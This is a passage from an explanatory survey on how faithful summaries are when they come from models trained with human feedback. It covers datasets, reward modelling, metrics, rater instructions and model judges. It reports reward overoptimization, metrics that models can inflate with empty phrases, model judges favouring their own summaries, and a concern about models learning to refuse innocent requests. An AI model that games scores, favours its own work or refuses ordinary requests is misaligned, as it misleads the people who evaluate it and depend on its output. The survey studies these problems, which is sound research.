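# Faithfulness of summaries produced by models trained with human feedback

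## Summaries, their sources and training on human preferences

Automatic summarization turns a long text into a short one that keeps the important information. Most summarization programs today are language models, which are neural networks that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. For years researchers trained them on articles paired with human-written summaries, adjusting the model to make those summaries more probable outputs. In 2019 researchers began training summarization models on human preferences. People compared summaries that a model had produced, and reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the kind they had chosen. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, developed the method at OpenAI, and variants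 of it are now a normal part of training chat assistants.

The raters paid to make these comparisons had the source text and could check every statement against it. Models trained on their choices still produced statements with no basis in the source. The penalty for such statements must have weakened or disappeared somewhere between the raters' instructions and the finished model, and this could have happened at any stage of training.

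### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful when the source supports every statement in it, and factual when every statement in it is true. Suppose an accurate news item reads: "The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday so that workers can repaint its upper platform. Visitors with tickets for that day can ask for a refund."

| Summary | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday for painting, and ticket holders can get their money back. | Yes | Yes |
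| The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday for painting, and ticket holders cannot get their money back. | No: the source rules it out | No |
| The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, will close on Monday for painting. | No: the source has no opening date | Yes |

The second and third summaries each contain an unsupported statement, which researchers often call a hallucination. The one in the second summary also contradicts the source. If the newspaper had the day wrong, the first summary would repeat the mistake and be faithful without being factual. In *FaithBench*, a collection of hard test cases, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a passage that describes water as having a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful.

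*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) defines a summary as consistent if the source entails every statement in it. A faithful summary can therefore paraphrase the source or make safe inferences from it.

Errors can also be classified by where the bad material comes from. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call an error intrinsic when the summary misuses material from the source and extrinsic when it adds material from outside. In one of their examples, the source article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A model that wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" made an intrinsic error, and one that wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" made an extrinsic one. Some intrinsic errors contradict the source, but the one about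 Khan doesn't, because the article merely fails to confirm that he had been mayor. Bao and colleagues use "intrinsic" only for what the passage contradicts, so counts of intrinsic errors from different papers may not measure the same thing.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add true information that is not in the source. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a summary that expands "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article never uses this fuller form, but most readers would welcome it. Maynez and colleagues also accept additions that are true and improve the summary. However, a reader who has only the summary cannot tell good additions from bad ones. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 machine summaries of news articles. They found that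 the model had added 441 items that were true and 421 that were false or impossible to confirm.

The risk of such errors depends on how a summary is made. An extractive summary consists of passages copied from the source, while an abstractive one puts the content into new words. Copying whole sentences makes it hard to state anything that isn't in the source, although a sentence can still mislead out of context.

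### Three collections of summaries

Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. Each pairs texts with human-written summaries, called reference summaries, which were by-products of publishing and not careful digests written to train models.

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset began as a reading test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, along with the bullet points both outlets print with their stories. They blanked out one name in a bullet point and had a model fill the gap from the article. Later researchers used the bullet points as summaries. News stories put the important information first, so lead-3, a very crude method that copies the first three sentences, does well on this dataset. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) compared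 lead-3 with ten abstractive models on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's words and phrases overlap with those of the reference summary. Lead-3 scored 40.2 on single words, and the ten models scored between 39.5 and 41.5.

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum to make copying from the article useless. They gathered 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, removed the introductory sentence of each, and used it as the summary of the rest. About 83 percent of the two-word sequences in these summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 54 percent for both CNN and the Daily Mail. A journalist tends to give a full name, job title or place in the opening sentence and rely on it afterwards, so removing that sentence may remove the information from the article.

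The third dataset, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), comes from the discussion site Reddit, where people who write long posts often add their own short summaries. The full collection has about three million posts. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it down to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments). About two thirds of these posts concern relationships. They preferred TL;DR to CNN/Daily Mail because simple copying does poorly on it. The writer of a Reddit summary knows more than the post contains and has no editor. In one of their examples, a young man asking for advice about a first date calls himself "a bit scared" in the post and "terrified" in his summary.

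### Errors before preference training

Unsupported statements were common before anyone trained summarizers on human preferences. Kryściński and colleagues compared 200 summaries by abstractive models of the time with their source articles and found consistency errors in 30 percent of them. One article described a teacher who tackled a student after the student had opened fire at a school, but in the summary, the teacher opened fire. The usual evaluations missed such errors because ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary, not with the source. The models made these serious errors even though they copied much of their wording from the articles. Their output overlapped far more with the first three sentences of the article than with the reference summary.

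XSum gave worse figures. Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles and, for each, the summaries of four models plus the journalist's own sentence. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported span in all 2,500 summaries, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google Search judged whether the unfaithful machine summaries were nonetheless true. The results, in percent of summaries:

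| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| Transformer, pretrained on general text | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| BBC journalists (reference) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not judged |

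The journalists' sentences contained outside material more often than those of any model, so the models were doing what they had been trained to do when they went beyond the article. However, the models made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists did. Imitation of the references cannot explain this difference, which points to a failure to work out what the article means.

Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but found that over 90 percent of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao and colleagues found a near-even split between true and false. The two studies tested different models, and part of the gap comes from their methods. Cao and colleagues judged single items. Maynez and colleagues judged whole sentences, so one false name made a sentence wrong even if its date was correct, and they counted a sentence as true only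 if all three annotators agreed.

### How imitation teaches a model to add things

Why would true additions in the training data produce false ones in the output? Imitation training minimizes the log loss, which for a source x and its reference y is

−log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that reference. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model therefore pays heavily for treating any reference as impossible, including one with content that nobody could have derived from the source. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, give the case of an article about a Microsoft software release whose headline ends in "Thursday", a day that the text supplied to the model does not mention. They sorted 300 headlines from Gigaword, another news dataset, by hand and found that 35 percent required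 new facts of this kind.

Suppose one training headline in ten ends with a weekday that the source text doesn't mention, and the five working days are equally common. If nothing in the text indicates which day is right, the model reaches its lowest loss by giving each day a 2 percent chance. One in ten headlines sampled from the model will then include a weekday, and four in five of those weekdays will be wrong, even though every weekday in the training data was right. The model has learned to add a weekday without having the information needed to choose the right one. Always choosing the most probable next word would suppress an addition this rare, but it would probably not help on XSum, where about three quarters of the reference summaries add something that isn't in the source.

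Removing the flawed references reduces the errors up to a point, as this account predicts. Kang and Hashimoto trained a model on all the examples for a while and then dropped those with the highest loss, because they had observed that headlines with new facts had an average loss 1.7 times that of the others. Raters judged the resulting model's headlines to be as accurate as the human ones. *CaPE* (2021) also reports that models hallucinate more when their training data is noisier. However, strict filtering left only 50,270 of XSum's 204,017 training examples, and the discarded ones also contained useful information about the task. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that dropping high-loss examples on XSum still left hallucinations in a considerable share of summaries, because references with unsupported names and dates do not always have a high loss.

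### From comparisons to a trained model

One reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for training on human judgment instead of imitation is that log loss does not treat an invented fact as a worse error than a poor choice between synonyms. Their process has four steps.

Training starts with language models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, pretrained on web pages, books and Wikipedia. These models are then trained, with supervision, to imitate the filtered Reddit summaries. Training on human feedback starts from the resulting models, including any habits they learned from those summaries.

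Next, a rater reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. The summaries may come from the current model, an earlier model or the original poster. Ziegler and colleagues had shown raters four summaries at a time. They asked for a choice rather than a score because people had trouble scoring consistently on an absolute scale. The 2020 dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

The third step replaces the raters with a prediction of what they would choose. A reward model is a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. The predicted probability that a rater prefers summary A to summary B depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

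P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50 percent. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training minimizes the pairwise loss

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all comparisons. If the reward model puts the preferred summary 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts it 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores accordingly. As only gaps matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the reference summaries average 0. They also used the scale to check their filtering of the dataset. The discarded Reddit summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 against them.

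In the last step the supervised model becomes a preference-trained one. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The quantity to maximize is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the summary under the model in training, π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the supervised model from the first step, and β sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, training leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while people like the summaries less. With β at 0.05, the larger model ended at an average log ratio of about 14, so the penalty lowered its reward by around 0.7 points per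 summary. The penalty can also preserve the supervised model's faults if the reward for removing them is small.

Raters take no part in the last step, training with PPO. It ran for a million summaries, roughly fifteen for every human comparison, so an error in how the reward model scores accuracy would affect training many times. The researchers repeated the cycle several times, collecting new comparisons on the improved model.

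The model receives a single number, r, for a summary's quality, with no separate scores for accuracy, coverage (how much of the important information the summary contains) or style. Raters were told to consider accuracy among other things, but they only chose between two whole summaries and didn't mark the words that decided their choice. Suppose their choices imply that one more important point adds 0.8 to r and one unsupported detail subtracts 0.5. A summary with both then scores 0.3 higher than a summary with neither. The reward model predicts that raters will prefer it 57 percent of the time, and PPO pushes the model toward it, so the unsupported detail appears despite its penalty.

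### Why summarization is a useful case

Summarization is a closed-domain task, meaning that a correct answer uses only information in the given input. Stiennon and colleagues considered an inaccurate summary of a news article easy to notice, because one only has to read the article. A rater who compares two answers to an open question, such as what side effects a drug has, may be unable to tell which is right, and can therefore prefer a confident falsehood. This inability is enough to explain many false statements by chat assistants. It explains much less about errors in summaries, where the rater has the source text on screen. The remaining possible causes are the instructions, the rater's attention, the weight given to accuracy, and the later training steps.

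Checking a summary against its source is not always easy. Bao and colleagues collected summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and the detectors turned out to be right about these only around half the time. They gave the summaries to annotators, most of whom were specialists in hallucination. The passages were mostly under 400 words long, yet in the first round, before the annotators discussed their verdicts, their agreement was in some cases no better than chance.

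## How unsupported statements are counted

Whether preference training kept the penalty for unsupported statements is a question about counts of those statements. Researchers count them in at least seven ways, and a summary can pass by one method and fail by another. Take this invented news item:

> A fire broke out at a warehouse in Leeds on Tuesday night. All twelve workers escaped unhurt, and firefighters put out the fire within three hours. Investigators will examine the building on Thursday.

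A model summarizes it as follows:

> An electrical fire broke out at a Leeds warehouse on Tuesday night. All twelve workers got out unhurt. Firefighters put the fire out within three hours.

The item gives no cause for the fire, so the word "electrical" is unsupported. The rest is faithful.

| Method | Procedure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no audit | A person decides whether the summary contains any unsupported statement | Unfaithful |
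| Graded scale | A person scores accuracy, here from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Span marking | A person marks the unsupported words | 1 word of 26 |
| Entailment model | A classifier estimates whether the item supports each sentence | 2 of 3 sentences supported |
| Question answering | A program answers questions from the item and from the summary, then compares the answers | 3 of 3 match, or 3 of 4 if one question concerns the cause |
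| Single claims | A program splits the summary into small statements and checks each one | 7 of 8 supported |
| Language model as judge | A general-purpose model reads both texts and gives a verdict | Unfaithful, or faithful if the judge overlooks a plausible detail |

### Counts by people

A yes/no audit gives the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement, which is easy to interpret. However, it counts a single unsupported word, such as "electrical", the same as an entirely invented story, and longer summaries have more chances to fail. Audits also take a lot of time, so they tend to be small. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, checked summaries of 30 articles. If 3 of 30 summaries fail, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 27 percent.

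A graded scale, such as the 1 to 7 accuracy scale used by Stiennon and colleagues, separates slips from serious errors. But an average of 6 can mean many small slips or a few serious errors. Researchers lose more information when they turn grades into yes/no labels for testing automatic detectors. Under the usual rule for SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine summaries of news articles, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, 2026). The Leeds summary, with a 4, would get the same label as a summary with a 1. In QAGS-C, another set of news summaries, the label depends on the majority of three experts for each sentence, so one strict expert can't fail a summary alone.

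Marked spans show where an error is and how much text it affects. Annotators may agree on an error but disagree about where it starts and ends. For example, one may mark "electrical" and another "An electrical fire". If the longer span is the reference, the shorter one scores 0 under a rule that requires identical spans, 0.71 on character overlap, and 1 under a rule that accepts any mark inside the reference span. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared such rules on 154 model outputs, each annotated by several people. When they scored each annotator against the majority of the others, the average was 0.29 for identical spans and 0.65 for character overlap, so a detector with those scores would be doing about as well as a person.

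### Counts by programs

An entailment model estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. SummaC, a widely used program of this kind, compares source and summary sentence by sentence and combines the scores. A faithful summary sentence can score low if its support is split between two distant parts of the source. *LongNovel* (2026), a set of detection tests on summaries of novel excerpts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, notes that entailment methods often miss errors at this scale because they accept only short inputs.

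Question-answering methods assume that a question should get the same answer from a faithful summary as from its source. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) uses GPT-3.5 to write a few yes/no questions about the summary and answer them twice, once from each text. When the summary's answer is "yes", a "no" from the article indicates a contradiction and an "unknown" indicates added material. The method misses any error that the questions don't cover. If the three questions about the Leeds summary concern the day, the workers and the firefighters, the summary gets a perfect score even if it has errors elsewhere.

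In principle, splitting a summary into single claims covers everything in it. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) had a language model list the claims and estimate the probability that the source supports each one, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole summary. Multiplication penalizes longer summaries, even if every claim is faithful. Eight claims at 95 percent each give a score of 66 percent, and twenty give 36 percent. Other programs report the share of supported claims, which depends on how finely they split the text. Counting one claim per sentence lowers the Leeds summary's score from 7 of 8 to 2 of 3.

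The share of supported claims also tends to fall as summaries get longer. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports this pattern and notes that a very short summary can score high while telling the reader too little. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a measure of coverage, because a model can raise its score by including less information.

Using a language model as judge takes the least work, but its accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. George and Stuhlmüller tested GPT-4 on HaluEval, a set of documents each with one correct summary and one containing a planted error. Its accuracy was 30.9 percent with a published prompt that included worked examples, and 75.5 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Splitting the summary into claims gave 76.2 percent. They also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific abstracts. They agreed with every "supported"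 verdict but with only 66 percent of the "unsupported" ones, so they cut the reported error rates by a third.

### How reliable the programs are

Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench* from summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose passages for which five detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed noisy passages, leaving 660 summaries of 66 passages. Annotators marked each suspect span as unwanted, benign (unsupported, but true or sensible enough for a reader to accept) or questionable (people could reasonably disagree), and each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, but 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a separate class.

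The error rate depends heavily on which labels count as errors. GPT-4o's rate is 39 percent if only unwanted spans count, 52 percent if questionable ones are added, and 66 percent if benign ones are included too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 49 to 84 percent, and its rank drops from fourth to a tie for seventh, because many of its additions were benign. The collection contains only hard cases, so these figures are not ordinary error rates.

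Bao and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and on unfaithful summaries. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 57.7 percent. The cases were selected using disagreements among five of the detectors, so low scores for those five partly reflect the selection, but GPT-4-Turbo was not one of them.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) retested judges on a slightly larger version of the collection. They dropped the benign and questionable summaries and used majority labels instead of the worst ones. GPT-4o's score, with essentially the same prompt, rose from 56.3 to 62.5 percent, and the best judge, o3-mini, reached 68.8 percent. GPT-4o scored between 80 and 85 percent with that prompt on three easier sets. Checking claim by claim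 raised one small detector's score from 52.6 to 66.7 percent on *FaithBench* but lowered another's from 79.4 to 73.3 percent on summaries from RAGTruth, one of the easier sets. The largest gain came from showing o3-mini how people had annotated the other nine summaries of the same article. This raised its score to 84.0 percent, but it works only for articles that people have already annotated.

Newer judge models do better on older test sets. Atasoy and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels of SummEval and QAGS-C in 86 to 89 percent of cases. Some of the mismatches were errors in the labels. When both models disagreed with the original SummEval label, two adjudicators sided with the models 87 percent of the time. After the labels were corrected, both models matched more than 90 percent of them on both sets. These results should be read with caution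 because the adjudicators saw the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Also, only 18 percent of SummEval summaries are labeled "inconsistent", so a program that approved everything would match 82 percent of the original labels.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five stronger judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge scored six summaries of the same source for faithfulness, and its ranking agreed with the human majority on 73 to 83 percent of pairs of summaries. The judges also favored their own summaries. For example, human summaries led Claude's by 0.49 points on a five-point scale when only the other four models judged, but by 0.26 points when Claude's own scores were included in the average.

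A program could agree closely with human labels without checking support, because unfaithful summaries may also differ from faithful ones in superficial ways, such as how many words they share with the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics for this problem: one based on question answering, one on entailment, three on specially trained models, and one on a prompt to GPT-4o-mini. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone. All six metrics did well on summaries for which the classifier's predictions were confident and correct, and much worse when its predictions were confident but wrong.

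The next test used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score, while a harmless paraphrase should barely change the score. The question-answering metric's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. Adding a random sentence from the source raised scores on four of the six metrics, often by as much as the correction did, even though it left the error in place.

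Even adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" to a summary raised the scores from the entailment metric and the three trained models by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a real correction. In one hand-picked case, the score of an unsupported claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The GPT-4o-mini judge was mostly unaffected by these tricks. A model trained on such a metric, as some later ones are, could therefore raise its score without becoming more faithful.

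### When the added detail is true

Suppose the investigators in Leeds later find a wiring fault. The summary is now factual but still unfaithful, so whether it counts as an error depends on the standard used. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using 900 answers to questions that people had labeled for factual correctness. Most judges matched the human labels more closely when prompted to check for factual correctness instead of support from the reference answer.

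A language model told to judge summaries using only the source may still draw on what it learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini encyclopedia articles altered to include false statements, along with one summary that repeated the falsehood and one that gave the truth. The summary that repeated the falsehood was faithful to the article, but the model scored the true one higher in 3.1 percent of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2 percent of cases.

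Separating true additions from false ones is even harder. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) inserted short descriptions into correct news summaries, some true (Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom") and some false (Belfast as "a city in America"). Language models acting as judges had to sort the summaries into faithful ones, ones with a true addition and ones with a false addition. True additions caused most of the difficulty. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, while random guessing scored 0.32.

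The choice of standard also affects whether models appear more faithful than people. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, had annotators count the sentences containing hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and in human reference summaries, with 50 sources for each of five tasks. Anything absent from the source counted. They also reported what share of the errors were extrinsic (added material) and not intrinsic (misused source material), which gives these counts:

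| Task | GPT-4, intrinsic | GPT-4, extrinsic | Human, intrinsic | Human, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Several news articles | 3 | 2 | 17 | 45 |
| English news, Chinese summary | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Program code | 6 | 3 | 5 | 41 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 44 | 107 |

The human references contain 151 errors, and GPT-4's summaries contain 43. If additions of information not in the source aren't counted as errors, the totals fall to 44 and 26. Most of the remaining gap comes from the summaries of several articles. On the other four tasks combined, the totals are 27 and 23. Counting additions as errors therefore accounts for most of GPT-4's advantage, but GPT-4 still has fewer errors when they are excluded.

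Liu and colleagues compared the human-written reference summaries of five datasets with the output of five models from 2026. They used four programs that split summaries into claims and check them against both the source and web pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. They argue that earlier studies put people at a disadvantage by checking summaries only against the source, because people more often add correct background while models more often make things up.

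Their own rerun without web pages supports this for only one dataset, SciNews, where the human summaries scored 0.052 below the model average. SciNews pairs research papers with news articles for general readers, and the writers of those articles often explain things that the papers assume readers know. On the other four datasets, which cover novels, news, recorded talks and EU law, the human summaries still scored 0.063 to 0.065 above the model average.

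Other differences between the studies must explain the rest of the disagreement with Pu and colleagues, and the human summaries are a likely one. Some references in XL-Sum, like those in XSum, go beyond the article. Gilhuly and Shahzad cite a manual review of XL-Sum, also built from BBC articles, in which 37 percent of the English references contained information that a reader could not infer. Liu and colleagues also paid people to write 120 new summaries under the same instructions as the models, and most of those instructions forbade outside information. The human lead in annotators' faithfulness scores grew on all five datasets. Length may also have helped the human summaries, since the human references were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, and shorter summaries tend to score higher on claim counts.

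Even two methods that check summaries against the same source can rank human and model summaries differently. On a sample of 24 SciNews papers, annotators who could consult the paper scored the human summaries 0.37 points higher for faithfulness than the model average, on a five-point scale. The claim-splitting programs, which also used the paper as evidence, had scored the human summaries lower than the model summaries on the full dataset. The annotators probably accepted accurate background that the programs counted as unsupported.

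## What raters were told and how their work was checked

Raters can penalize an unsupported statement only if they look for it, find it and treat it as a fault. OpenAI has published instructions and agreement figures for three projects that relied on raters to do this. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained summarizers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that carries out many kinds of written requests. Summarization made up 4.2 percent of the customer requests in its reward model data. The 2019 project had the clearest rule against unsupported content but the weakest control over its raters.

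### The wording of the instructions

The 2019 instructions for Reddit posts, only a few lines long, said that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. The only fault they listed was including information that doesn't appear in the text. For news articles, Ziegler and colleagues added a second fault, quotations that don't appear word for word in the article. They also gave Scale AI, the company that supplied the raters, about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. The instructions didn't penalize copying, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences.

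Raters had to pick the best of four summaries. Showing four at once saves time because the rater reads the source only once, but the choice reveals little about errors when all four summaries contain one. Ziegler and colleagues judged only 6 of 30 Reddit summaries by the starting model to be accurate. If each summary independently has a 20 percent chance of being accurate, all four are inaccurate in 41 percent of cases (0.8⁴). The rater must then choose an inaccurate summary, and the reward model learns to score it above the other three.

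Stiennon and colleagues gave raters six qualities to consider when comparing two summaries, listed from most to least weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Accuracy therefore ranked below being easy to read. Raters had no firm rules for trading one quality against another and were supposed to learn this through practice and feedback. They judged accuracy by whether the summary had the same information as the post. A summary can fail that test by omitting information or by adding it, so the test mixes faithfulness with coverage. The excerpt from these instructions printed in the paper has no line like the one from 2019 that names added information as a fault.

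The same paper contains a much stricter rule for evaluating finished models, a separate task in which raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality.

| | Comparing two summaries | Scoring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Place of accuracy | Third of six qualities | The only quality |
| Any unsupported statement, however small | No fixed effect | 5 at most |
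| A substantial unsupported statement | No fixed effect | 4 |
| A summary that is wholly wrong or made up | No fixed effect | 1 |
| Use of the result | Training the reward model | Evaluating the models |

The accuracy rubric is close to the definition of faithfulness. It covers additions as well as contradictions, and a summary must have no misleading implications to score 7. But the reward model was trained only on the comparisons, in which a rater who knew the strict rule could still prefer the summary that broke it. Even in the evaluations, the cap applied only to the accuracy score. Raters could consider anything they thought important when giving the overall score, so a summary with a 5 for accuracy could still get a 7 overall.

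Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT's raters different priorities in training and in evaluation. Raters who produced training labels put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Raters in the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really care about. They did not use that order in training because it raised difficult questions about when a model should refuse a request. Acceptable risk differs between applications, and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests. This concern is reasonable for dangerous requests. However, the training order also applied to summaries, where the concern has little bearing because a model can leave out an invented detail without refusing anything.

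The appendix prints an excerpt from the evaluation instructions. One of its examples of truthful behavior is that, in tasks like summarization, the output uses only information from the input and makes up no details. A line under helpfulness also warns against assuming extra context, but makes an exception for facts about the world. If a summary of a news item about repainting the Eiffel Tower adds the year the tower opened, the truthfulness line rules that out, but the helpfulness exception seems to allow it.

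Even these instructions let raters prefer the less truthful of two outputs if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Under this rule, a full summary of a news story with one small invented detail can rank above a sparse but faithful one. Raters labeling training data put helpfulness first, so they presumably had more freedom to make the same choice. Raters also marked whether each output contained a hallucination, and the finding that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 is based on these marks. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

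### Working conditions and quality control

In 2019, raters compared new summaries from the model while it was training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model generated the text.

Scale AI checked the raters with test questions. A few trusted raters learned the task first, and the comparisons that several of them agreed on became the test questions. Scale AI then mixed these in with the real questions it gave freelancers, and removed freelancers who did badly. But the test questions became distinguishable from the real ones as the trained model's style changed, because all the test summaries came from the starting model. Some of a freelancer's labels might already have been used to train the reward model by the time that person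 failed. Researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. The test also could not reveal a bad habit that the trusted raters shared, because the right answers were the ones they agreed on.

Raters' work had been even harder to check in an earlier version of the task, in which they gave scores from 1 to 10. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a rater could pass the checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted as raters got used to the changing summaries.

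Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect labels in large batches and train between batches. Stiennon and colleagues did this and also put far more effort into their raters. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that raters in the earlier project had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers considered average. The new project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the direct incentive to rush, although they still had to meet a minimum speed to stay on.

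The researchers first made many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a small group of raters before drafting the instructions. New raters then went through paid training. For some of the practice comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards they could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes in video calls. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's work came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare raters. To detect changes in the raters' standards, the researchers put comparisons between supervised summaries and reference summaries into most batches. The share of raters preferring one kind over the other stayed roughly constant, which suggests that standards did not drift much, but this check could not detect standards that were too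 lenient from the start.

Raters compared two summaries on a 9-point scale that ran from confidence in one to confidence in the other, which recorded how sure they were but not why. The reward model's loss uses only which summary the rater preferred, so a hesitant choice of a fuller summary over a more faithful one counts as much as a confident choice. Stiennon and colleagues used the confidence ratings mainly to select reliable labels for testing reward models. Leaving the less confident labels out of the training data made the reward model less accurate.

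For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after screening candidates on how well they recognized sensitive text, how closely their rankings of outputs matched the researchers', and how well they answered sensitive requests. Candidates also reported which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. None of these tests specifically covered checking a text against its source. Raters ranked four to nine outputs per request, so checking summaries carefully would have meant comparing up to nine texts with the source.

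### Reading the summary before the post

Before each comparison, Stiennon and colleagues had raters read the summaries without the original post and write down what each one seemed to mean. They found that these notes, which they called "naive interpretations," brought out ambiguities that a rater might miss after reading the post.

The Reddit post about a first date is an example. The young man had met the girl only a few days earlier, and he mentions a previous girlfriend of three years with whom he never went on dates. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who reads only this might think that he is taking his girlfriend of three years on a first date, or that he is dating again after a breakup. A rater who has already read the post knows what he meant and may not notice the problem, but with a written naive interpretation, the rater can see that the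 summary was misleading.

A naive interpretation does not expose the same summary's exaggeration of "a bit scared" into "terrified", because the word is clear. The rater would write that a young man is terrified about a date, and would notice the exaggeration only if they then looked for that feeling in the post. The same is true of most invented names, dates and causes, which tend to be fluent and specific. The method therefore catches summaries that mislead through unclear wording, but raters catch a clear, false statement only if they separately check it against the source.

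Writing the interpretation may help with that check by giving the rater a list of things to look for. But a rater who has read and written down that a fire was electrical may later remember this as part of the news item. Stiennon and colleagues don't report a comparison of raters with and without this step, so its effect on unsupported statements is unknown.

### What the agreement rates measure

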